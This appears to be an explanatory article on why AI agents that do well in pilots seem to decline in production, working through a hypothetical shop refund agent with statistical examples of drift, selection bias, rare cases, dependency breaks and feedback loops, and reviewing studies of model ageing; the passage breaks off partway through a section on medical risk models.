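# Why AI agents that impress in a pilot get worse after months in production

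## What a pilot measures, and what "getting worse" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools such as databases, browsers or other software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents mainly by these tools, which let the system act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Organisations usually try an agent in a pilot, a short, limited trial that helps them decide whether to deploy it. If they go ahead, the agent moves into production, routine use on real work with real consequences and no planned end. A recurring complaint is that agents do well in the pilot but disappoint after some months in production. Older machine-learning systems drew the same complaint, and researchers who studied them identified several of the likely causes.

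The line between pilot and production is not sharp. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and asked whether their system was in pilot or production. The survey defined a pilot as a system that reaches a controlled group of users or environments, and a production system as one that serves its intended users in live operation. The analysis pools the two as "deployed agents", so its figures do not describe production alone.

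### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the returns policy, looks up the order, decides whether the customer qualifies and writes the result to the customer's record. During a four-week pilot, staff check 300 requests and find that the agent handled 276 (92%) correctly, meaning that the decision followed the policy and the resulting record was correct.

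The shop is invented, but it resembles the retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a test that gives customer-service agents a policy, a database of users, products and orders, and tools for returns and exchanges. The retail policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to identify the customer, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and pass any request outside its powers to a human.

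With 300 requests, a true success rate anywhere between about 88% and 95% would fit the pilot's result. The pilot also tried each request only once, and an agent may handle the same request differently the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running every task several times, taking the success rate p on each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that solves the same 92% of requests every time and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 92% chance of solving each request has the same average success rate but scores only 0.71. If the shop's agent is of the second kind, rerunning the 276 requests it solved would produce about 22 failures even if nothing had changed. The shop could easily mistake these for regressions, which are cases the system handled correctly before a change and gets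 wrong after it.

The grading can also be misleading. *τ-bench* scores an agent automatically by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers and then judge whether the agent had succeeded. The participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. A shop that counts matching records in the pilot and customer complaints afterwards could see a decline caused entirely by the change in measurement.

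The conditions of the trial also affect the result. The shop picks the cases, and perhaps leaves out business customers and orders from abroad. Staff know about the trial and watch it closely. Someone has just tidied up the policy document. The order database stays as it is for the four weeks, which include no Christmas season and little staff turnover. Some of this is prudent. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often deploy to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and human oversight is easier to arrange. But the result then describes agents under close supervision. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that testing before release mostly takes place in controlled environments that cannot reproduce real use.

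A short pilot can also end before anyone discovers the agent's mistakes. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund may complain the same day, while a refund that the shop should have refused may show up only in the quarterly accounts. Label delay is the time between a system's output and the moment anyone can tell whether it was right. This delay can be long. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers learn of errors through later financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

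### How a working agent comes to fail

Data drift is a change over time in the mix of inputs a system receives. Suppose 250 of the 300 pilot requests were plain returns, and the agent got 240 of them right (96%). The other 50 involved gifts or missing order numbers, and it got 36 of those right (72%). If the harder requests make up half of the total after Christmas, the agent's overall success rate drops from 92% to 84%, even though it handles each type as well as before.

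Concept drift is a change over time in the right answer to the same input, as when the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14. A customer who writes on day 20 is owed a refund before the change but not after it. An agent that looks up the current policy each time may still get this right, but one that works from an old copy, or from examples in its instructions that assume 30 days, will keep approving the refund. Papers define "data drift" and "concept drift" differently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, matches data drift with "virtual" drift and concept drift with "real" drift, and notes that some authors use "concept drift" only for gradual change. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which includes data drift.

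An edge case is an input so rare that the pilot did not contain it or did not test it. For the refund agent, this might be an order the customer paid for partly with a gift card and partly with a bank card that has since expired. If one request in a thousand is like this, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none. At 10,000 requests a month, the shop will get about ten. The agent may never have been able to handle them, in which case production exposes a weakness it already had during the pilot.

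Integration decay is failure caused by changes in the models, tools, data feeds or web pages a system depends on. Suppose a database supplier starts writing dates with the month first instead of the day. A delivery on 3 April now appears as 04/03, and the agent reads it as 4 March and refuses a return that is well within the allowed window. This is a silent failure, a wrong or empty result with no error message. Rabanser and colleagues include altered date formats and renamed parameters in their robustness tests for this reason.

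*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents one such change in GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accepted an instruction to create a code repository that gave only a name, but the older version made the repository public and the newer one made it private. An operator who went back to the older version for an unrelated reason could therefore publish code that was meant to stay private. Some tools disappear altogether. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *MCPEvol-Bench* that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

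Monitoring neglect, the lapse of checks that would reveal a fall in quality, lets wrong refunds continue for longer but doesn't cause them. During the pilot, a supervisor reads every decision before the money goes out. Six months later she clicks "approve" down a long queue, and when she changes jobs, the weekly check on a sample of closed cases stops. There are signs of this in coding work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which would partly explain the high rate. Anthropic's earlier usage data showed that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the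 agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less attention.

### Telling the readings apart

Six months after launch, the shop's manager says the refund agent has got worse. Its quality may actually have fallen, so that it now mishandles requests it would have handled correctly at launch. Any of the mechanisms above except edge cases and monitoring neglect can cause this, either for a given request or on average.

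But the agent may have done worse in production than in the pilot from the first day. Zhou and colleagues ran one customer-service agent on the same 165 tasks with human participants and with language models that played the customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with the simulated customers, who were more polite, more patient and quicker to supply every detail. A company that piloted with simulated customers and launched with real ones could see success fall by 14 points at launch and mistake the drop for deterioration. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated customers led to overestimates on moderately difficult retail tasks but to underestimates on hard ones. Prediction models, which estimate an outcome from recorded data, show similar gaps. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*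 (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a widely installed sepsis-risk model that did substantially worse in hospitals than its vendor had claimed, though this does not show that the model deteriorated.

A third possibility is that the tasks have grown longer. Staff who trust the refund agent may start to give it disputes that involve several orders. In Anthropic's data, its coding agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Longer tasks can be much harder to complete. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), every model fell from near-perfect success to almost none within sixteen steps on the task that required tools.

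Finally, quality may have held steady while expectations or costs rose. At 92% accuracy, the agent made 24 errors in the pilot. At 10,000 requests a month, the same rate produces 800 errors a month. The manager who receives the complaints has reason to be unhappy, even though the agent is as good as it was. The same is true of a shop that discovers how many hours its staff spend checking the agent's work.

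Grading a random sample from the first week of production in the same way as the pilot largely shows whether an agent declined or was never as good as the pilot suggested. Few other measurements can distinguish the two.

| What happened | First week of production | Month six, same grading | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality fell | Near 92% | Lower | The same types of request fail more often |
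| The pilot overstated quality | Well below 92% | About the same as week one | Errors cluster in cases the pilot left out or made easy |
| The work became longer or harder | Near 92% | Lower | Success is unchanged within each type and length |
| Expectations or costs rose | Near 92% | Near 92% | Volume, checking time or the target has moved |

In practice several of these will happen at once, and one then wants to know how much each contributes. Cai and colleagues offer a method for prediction models. Call the error rate on requests of type x in the pilot P(x) and in production L(x), and construct a shared mix S of the types that are common in both periods. The rise in the overall error rate is then the sum of three differences:

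- the average of P over S, minus the average of P over the pilot's mix;
- the average of L over S, minus the average of P over S;
- the average of L over the production mix, minus the average of L over S.

The top line is large when hard requests of a familiar type have become more common, the middle line when the same types of request now fail more often, and the bottom line when the agent does badly on types that were rare or absent in the pilot. In the paper's example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. An overall split can still hide a steep decline for a small group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) adds a search for badly affected subgroups.

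With an agent, the middle line combines causes that need different repairs. A shorter returns window and a misread date both raise the error rate on ordinary requests. The shop can separate these causes if it saved the 300 pilot requests, the policy and a copy of the database. It first reruns the requests under the original conditions, several times to average out variation in the agent's answers. A drop in accuracy points to the model or its instructions. The shop then connects the agent to today's database, and a further drop points to integration decay. Finally, it grades the answers by today's policy to reveal any concept drift.

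A saved test like this keeps the denominator fixed, so error rates can be compared between versions. *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, claims this advantage for its frozen records over live inspection, which doesn't give comparable rates. Gains on a saved test can also track gains in customer satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compared successive versions of an agent that handles card deliveries and found that versions with larger gains in offline tests tended to have larger gains in satisfaction. This finding is more relevant to choosing between versions than to whether one version will keep performing well for a year.

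A test on old requests misses new kinds of request. Customers also adjust to the agent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that people may bring different tasks to a different model, so a comparison on fixed tasks and a live comparison can rank two models differently. A better refund agent might attract harder requests and therefore have a lower live success rate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping both kinds of measurement and investigating if the gap between them grows. Many organisations lack what they need to do this. Rao and colleagues report that the difficulties named by participants in the NIST workshops included missing baselines, too few reliable right answers and the burden of long-term tracking.

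Pilots that never reached production are a separate matter from agents that got worse there. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that only 12% of AI proofs of concept at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie went on to wide use. A project can stop because the agent was poor, the money ran out, or nobody had built the systems to run it on. Neither the 12% figure nor the much-repeated claim that 95% of AI pilots fail measures decline in production.

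### Why the kind of evidence matters

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Arithmetic, including numerical models of decline, can show that a fall is possible but not that it is common. Tests on dated records, in which researchers build a model on older data and try it on newer data, measure ageing precisely but leave out the staff and software around the model. Observations of deployed systems include the staff and software, but make causes hard to separate. Experiments isolate a cause, but the researchers choose which changes to make. Studies of code find weaknesses that may not have done any harm. Published accounts of failures over-represent the spectacular ones, and surveys collect what people believe about their systems.

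Long records exist mostly for older prediction models, such as those that hospitals and lenders use, while agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic still wrote of the "early days of agent adoption", and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use it observed. Lorica points out that most published results from companies that run agents come from the companies themselves or their vendors. Findings about drift in prediction models probably apply partly to agents, since inputs and correct answers change over time for both. They are less useful for understanding failures that start in a tool, because many of those models only return a score and don't change any records.

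## How performance can fall when nobody touches the system

An agent's success rate can fall even if its owner never changes the AI model, the instructions or the code around them. Five simple models show how. Because their numbers are illustrative, the models can show that a fall of a certain size is possible but not that it is common.

### Picking the best pilot

Suppose a company runs 20 pilots, each on 50 cases, and all 20 agents have a true success rate of 80%. By chance, the measured rates will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 90%. The company deploys that agent, and it gets 80% right in production. The agent is as good as it was in the pilot, but its measured success rate has dropped ten points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When someone picks a result because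 it is extreme, the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), other fields call it the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse or post-decision surprise.

Researchers measure the winner's curse in different ways. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The first is between the winner's measured result and the result of the truly best option. The second is between the winner's measured result and its own true result, and a company that wonders why its agent got worse needs this one. The two gaps are equal in the example because all 20 agents are equally good.

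A pass mark has the same effect, even with a single pilot. If the company deploys only agents that score at least 85%, an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 19% chance of passing a 50-case pilot. Its average score when it passes is 88%, so it will then appear to lose eight points on average in production.

Real agents differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for that share, s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true rates and e is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If s is 4 points and e is 5.7, one third of the lead is genuine. The top scorer among 20 such agents would score roughly 92% in its pilot and roughly 84% in production.

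Hu and Tang also measured the effect by letting language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. With a test of 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The gap is probably smaller for a company that chooses once, because these systems chose repeatedly using the same items.

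Larger pilots reduce the problem: with 500 cases each, the best of the 20 equal agents would overshoot by only about three points. The company can also retest the winner on fresh cases before launch. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh items were enough to remove the bias in reported gains on average, although single estimates were still off by about six points.

Regression to the mean should show up in the first week of production, so it can't by itself explain an agent that gets steadily worse. But a dashboard that reports the success rate over all cases so far, including the pilot, can make the drop look gradual. If the pilot had 50 cases at 90% and production adds 50 a month at 80%, the reported rate will be 85% after one month, 82.5% after three and 81.4% after six.

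### A harder mix of requests

In a simpler version of the shop's Christmas example, the agent gets 95% of routine requests right and 60% of unusual ones. If 10% of requests are unusual, its success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If 30% are unusual, it is 84.5%. This decline can happen at any time and as gradually as the requests change. It can also reverse. If the unusual share shrinks to 5%, the success rate rises to 93.3%.

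If X is the request and Y is the right answer, their joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X). *Frouros* (2022), a paper on software for detecting drift, defines data drift as a change in P(X) and concept drift as a change in P(Y|X). The agent's overall success rate is the sum of P(x) a(x) over all request types x, where a(x) is its success rate on type x. The drop from 91.5% to 84.5% comes only from a change in the weights P(x).

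*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, explains that some researchers call a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), "virtual" drift because it doesn't move the decision boundary, the line between inputs that call for different answers. A model that had found the right boundary would need no correction. But the refund agent's boundary is wrong for many unusual requests, and the change in mix makes those mistakes more frequent.

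Concept drift lowers a(x) instead. Suppose each request needs a yes or no answer, and a new policy reverses the right answer for 8% of routine requests. An agent that sticks to the old policy now gets only 5% of these right, the ones it used to get wrong. Its success on routine requests falls from 95% to 87.8%. With a tenth of requests unusual, as before, the overall rate falls to 85.0%, almost the same as with the harder mix, so the company can't tell from the overall rate which of the two changes happened.

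The calculation for the harder mix assumes that success within each type of request stays constant, which depends on how the company defines the types. Suppose half the unusual requests concern gifts, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and half lack an order number, where it succeeds 40% of the time. If gifts fall to a quarter of the unusual requests, success on unusual requests drops from 60% to 50%. A company that records only "routine" and "unusual" would conclude that the agent had become worse at unusual requests, when only the mix of those requests had changed.

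More detailed types avoid this mistake but leave fewer examples of each. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use the same weighted average to split accuracy into one term for situations that the data cover well and one for those they cover thinly. They sorted motion-sensor recordings from two people into 14 activities, then subdivided those by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 types. With still finer sorting, about 95% of expected use fell into types with fewer than five examples. The method of Cai and colleagues has a related limit because its results depend on which features the analyst uses to define a type. The same fall in performance can count as a change in mix under one choice of features and as a change in the right answers under another.

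### Rare cases

The 74% chance that a pilot of 300 requests misses a one-in-a-thousand type is 0.999³⁰⁰. The usual way to estimate how common an unseen type could be is the rule of three, which Painsky (2022) derives in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. A type with share θ is missing from n independent cases with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives θ ≈ 3/n. If none of the 300 pilot requests involved an expired card, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that such requests make up less than 1% of the total. At 10,000 requests a month, there could still be up to 100 of them.

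The figure is an upper limit, so the true share may be far lower. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. The rule also covers only one type, chosen in advance. For k types, a standard correction raises the limit to ln(k/0.05)/n, which is 2% for 20 types and 300 cases. The correction requires a complete list of types, which the shop doesn't have, but Painsky derives a limit that works without one.

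The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next request will be of a type the pilot never contained. The estimate is the number of types that appeared exactly once in the pilot, divided by the number of requests in the pilot. Suppose there are 200 rare types, each making up one request in 2,000, or a tenth of all requests together. A pilot of 300 requests will on average contain about 28 of these types, about 26 of them exactly once. The estimate is then 26/300, or 8.7%, close to the missing types' true share of about 8.6%.

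The estimate from a single pilot may be less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of cases. For 300 cases and 95% confidence, this limit is about 30 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful, although the error in an example like this one will normally be a few points at most. Some assumptions about the distribution are unavoidable because no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

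Edge cases don't raise an agent's error rate over time if the pilot was representative and the traffic stays the same, although people often blame an agent's decline on their accumulation. If an agent always fails on a type of request that makes up one in a thousand, its accuracy is on average 0.1 percentage points lower as a result, both in the pilot and in every later month. Most pilots of 300 requests contain none of this type and slightly overstate the agent's accuracy. The rest contain at least one, which is more than the expected 0.3, and understate it. These errors cancel out when averaged over all possible pilots.

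The number of errors does grow. If nobody corrects them, the shop's ten or so wrong refunds of this type a month will add up to about 60 after six months. The chance that at least one failure has occurred grows too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives this chance as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance of failure on query i. A failure that happens once in 10,000 requests has a 3% chance of appearing in a pilot of 300 requests, 63% in the first month and 99.8% within six months. So the manager will keep hearing about problems that never came up in the pilot, even if the agent is as reliable as ever.

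If traffic doesn't change, new kinds of failure should become less frequent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this condition, the probability that the next session brings a new kind of failure never rises. The researchers drew at random from about 5,000 recorded sessions of real coding agents, used a language model to identify the failures, and found that the probability fell slowly from about 0.15 to below 0.1. Because they drew from a fixed collection, the experiment can't show whether real traffic stays the same. Ordinary software testing shows a similar decline. In one automated test described in *STADS* (2018), the estimated chance that the next input would take the program down a new path fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24.

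Rare cases lower the success rate itself only if one of these assumptions fails. If the shop left odd requests out of the pilot, the success rate will be lower than in the pilot from launch. If odd requests become more common later, for instance because the shop starts selling to businesses, the rate will fall as the mix changes. It will also fall if uncorrected errors cause further errors. But if the shop finds and fixes one kind of failure after another, its agent should improve.

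### Changes in what the system depends on

An agent may rely on a dozen components that other people maintain, such as a language model, a payment service and an order database. If each has a 2% chance per month of a breaking change, the probability that none of them breaks in a given month is 0.98¹², or 78%, so most four-week pilots would finish without a breaking change. That probability falls to 23% over six months and 5% over a year. The chance of completing a single task without error can shrink in the same way as the number of steps grows.

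The 2% is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. At 1% a month, 48% of systems would be unaffected after six months. Liu and colleagues found that remote MCP servers stop working much faster than either rate. The calculation also assumes that the dependencies break independently. If all 12 came from one supplier who changed them together, with a 2% chance each month, 89% of systems would be unaffected after six months.

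Repairs matter even more. If nobody fixes anything, 77% of systems will have at least one broken dependency after six months. If someone fixes every break within a week, only about 5% of systems will have one at any time, and that share won't grow. Breaks that produce an error message are more likely to be fixed quickly than silent ones. If a quarter of breaks are silent and nobody finds them, about 30% of systems will have at least one silent break after six months.

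The decline then comes in steps. If each silent break lowers an agent's accuracy by five points, 70% of agents will have lost no accuracy after six months, and the rest will have lost five points or more. The average across all agents falls smoothly, by about 1.8 points in six months, but hardly any individual agent declines that way.

### Outputs that change later inputs

Finally, a system can change the data it will receive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

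Standard machine learning looks for the model that performs best on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. In their notation, D(θ) is the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ, and the model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the model can influence both which cases appear and how they turn out. It can therefore cause both data drift and concept drift.

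The original paper gives the example of a coin that would land heads 70% of the time, except that publishing a forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by a tenth of the excess. A model trained on old flips forecasts 70%. Once that forecast is public, the coin lands heads 72% of the time. A retrained model forecasts 72%, which moves the true figure to 72.2%, and after a few more rounds both settle at about 72.2%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. A forecast of 75% would have a slightly lower average squared error, because it would push the true figure to 72.5% and make the coin more predictable.

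Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Without such conditions, retraining can go back and forth forever. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, each new model will be wrong as soon as someone uses it. Retraining can also converge to the worst possible model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where it does.

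In the original theory, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data distribution, however long it has been in use. The theory therefore predicts a single shift for a system that nobody retrains, which can explain a drop after launch but not a slow decline. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops this assumption because people may take time to learn how a system behaves. In one version of the paper's setup, a share δ of each period's data comes from the distribution that the deployed model would eventually produce, and the remaining 1 − δ comes from the previous period's distribution.

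Suppose 10% of the refund agent's requests are unusual at launch, but the agent's behaviour would eventually raise that share to 30%, perhaps because customers learn that it is generous with complicated stories. Let δ be 0.25 per month, and let the success rate stay at 95% on ordinary requests and 60% on unusual ones. The agent's overall success rate then falls as follows.

| Months after launch | Unusual requests | Overall success |
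|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 26.4% | 85.7% |
| Eventually | 30.0% | 84.5% |

This is the pattern people complain about, a good start followed by months of decline, and it requires no change to the agent. But whether performance falls or rises depends on what the customers learn. If they learned to include their order numbers, the agent's success rate would rise. The decline would also stop early if most of the shop's customers were new each month and couldn't learn from one another.

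An agent can also get worse by writing errors into records that it later reads. Suppose each customer contacts the shop once a month, and the agent reads the customer's record before it decides. It makes an error in 8% of cases if the record is correct and in 40% if the record is wrong. Each error on a correct record leaves that record wrong. If the next correct decision also repairs the record, the overall error rate rises from 8% to just under 12% and stays there. If nothing repairs the records, 39% of them are wrong after six months, and the error rate is about 21% and still climbing towards 40%. A four-week pilot that starts with clean records and handles each customer once would show an error rate of 8% in both cases.

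## Prediction models measured as they age

Hospitals, airlines and stock exchanges have kept dated records for many years, so researchers can directly measure how an unchanged prediction model ages. A few studies have also followed models while hospital staff were using them.

### Tests on dated records

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), the most widely quoted test, dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The researchers assembled 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained four standard types of model on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a gradient-boosted model (trees added one by one to correct earlier errors) and a neural network. This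 gave 128 pairings of model and dataset, all predicting a number, such as tomorrow's temperature.

For each pairing, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained a model on the year of data before a random launch date and tested it on data from a random later date. The model's age is the time between launch and test. The researchers divided the model's mean squared error at that age by its mean squared error at launch. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at launch, and a ratio of 2 means its typical error has grown by about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41).

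Vela and colleagues report that 91% of the 128 pairings degraded, but they don't state how far the error had to rise to count as degradation. The study also contains far fewer than 128 independent tests, because airports and share prices supply 26 of the 32 datasets and four models share each dataset. The researchers did guard against easy failures by leaving out datasets with gaps or sudden jumps and keeping only pairings in which the new model explained roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

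The models aged in several ways. In some pairings, the error grew gradually, at a linear rate or slower. In others, it stayed close to its starting level for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to fail, so even a six-month pilot would have given no warning. In a third group, the median error barely moved, but the gap between the better and worse simulated deployments widened. A company running one such model could learn little about its own deployment from the average over many.

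The errors of models that predicted flight delays and clinic waiting times rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even though the researchers had seen no seasonal pattern in the data. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger yearly cycle in its errors, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. A check six months after launch may therefore find a model at its least accurate, and the same model may be accurate again six months later.

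Vela and colleagues found that a linear regression stayed accurate for years on the same dataset where a neural network failed after one. The comparison shows that the amount of visible drift in the data is a poor guide to the damage, because models differ in how they cope with it. A random forest, for example, can't predict a value higher than any in its training data, so it will fail on a steadily rising share price, whereas a linear model may follow the rise. An alarm that goes off whenever the inputs change will therefore give false warnings for some models and miss failures in others. The comparison is also the paper's best evidence for its conclusion that drift in the data can't by itself explain why models fail. But a frozen model applies the same formula to every input, so its average error can change only if the inputs or the right answers change.

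### How 91% became a claim about language models

Blogs and vendors have since applied the result to a different technology, large language models (LLMs). tianpan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* cites "industry data" for the claim that 91% of production LLMs show measurable behavioural drift within 90 days of deployment. The same blog repeats the claim in *The Model Upgrade Trap* (2026), while its *AI Feature Decay* (2026) applies the 91% to "ML systems" that nobody actively maintains. CoreProse, a service that generates articles automatically, opens its advice on LLMs and agents by saying that 91% of models degraded "across 32 datasets". That version clearly comes from Vela and colleagues, and the others probably do too.

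The study tested no language models and no systems in production. Its simulated models aged by up to half the length of each dataset, which covered several years, and the paper reports no result for the first 90 days. It also did not measure "behavioural drift", which could mean any change in a model's answers, including an improvement. The 91% figure applies only to the pairings the researchers chose, not to all deployed prediction models. The claim about production LLMs may be true, but this study does not support it.

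### Language models and newer text

Researchers can test language models on dated text in much the same way. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small language models from scratch, each on web text from a single year between 2013 and 2025, and measured how well each predicted text from the other years. Some years' text is harder to predict, so they took each model's loss on a test year and subtracted the loss of a model trained on that year. This difference grew steadily with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older.

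This shows that ordinary writing drifts away from what a frozen language model learned, but not that the model gets worse at useful tasks. To test performance on such tasks, Thomas and colleagues gave dated questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. As the material became more recent, scores fell on a task that asks which papers a scientific text cites but rose on questions about news articles. The scientific texts end in 2025 and the news articles in 2020, both before the model's release in 2026, so these trends probably have more to do with the material than with the model's age.

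A test score reflects the period its test material came from, which matters to anyone who relies on a pilot. Across 19 open-source models and 12 dated collections, the previous year's score predicted the next year's better than any older score did, with an average error about a third lower than the usual practice of pooling all earlier years. On a coding test, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the available score was twelve months old instead of one. This happened whether scores were rising or falling, so an old pilot result becomes less informative even if the system hasn't declined.

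Apparent ageing also depends on how researchers write the test. *Test of Time* (2025) compared models' scores on material from before and after their training data ended. Scores did not drop after that date on multi-step reasoning questions that a language model had written from research papers. But most models did worse on the newer papers when the researchers took fill-in-the-blank questions directly from the text. The researchers suggest that rewriting made the papers unrecognisable to the models. If so, part of the drop on the fill-in-the-blank questions comes from an unfair advantage on old papers, which the models may have memorised. The models never had that advantage on a customer's new problems.

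Other tests compare an old model with a newer one. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small open models on the earlier requests and their answers, trained matching models on data that ran up to the test period, and had GPT-4o judge which of the two gave better replies to new requests. The older models lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied most of the rest. They therefore lost about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, a small disadvantage that tended to grow as the training data got older.

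The paper's abstract gives a much more alarming figure, "73% average loss". This is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. It also averages the results for time with those of two other experiments, in which models were tested on requests from a different group of users or a different place and lost 87% to 88% of comparisons. Those experiments are more relevant to a company that moves an agent from its pilot users to everyone else than to one that leaves it running. The researchers also read a sample of the requests and noticed that later ones tended to be longer and contain more detailed formatting instructions.

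A model can fall behind a newer one without getting any worse. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening performance gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one that researchers updated every month. Part of such a gap may come from the updated model getting better. The gap is useful to an organisation deciding whether to update, but a manager who says the agent has got worse is usually comparing it with its own past performance.

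Models tested on text from different periods can show small absolute declines. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested text classifiers on scientific papers, and the most durable lost only about 2.5% to 3%. But more capable models don't necessarily age better. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, summarises earlier work on a test named FreshBench, where newer language models scored higher overall but often declined faster on tasks about events after their release.

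### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Studies of medical models usually measure two kinds of accuracy, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have an outcome above people who won't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome.

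Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of deterioration for 100 patients and a 30% risk for another 100. If 10 patients in the first group and 30 in the second deteriorate, the model is perfectly calibrated. There are 40 × 160 = 6,400 ways to pair a patient who deteriorated with one who didn't. The patient who deteriorated has the higher score in 2,700 of these pairs and the same score in 3,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (2,700 + 1,500) / 6,400 = 0.66.

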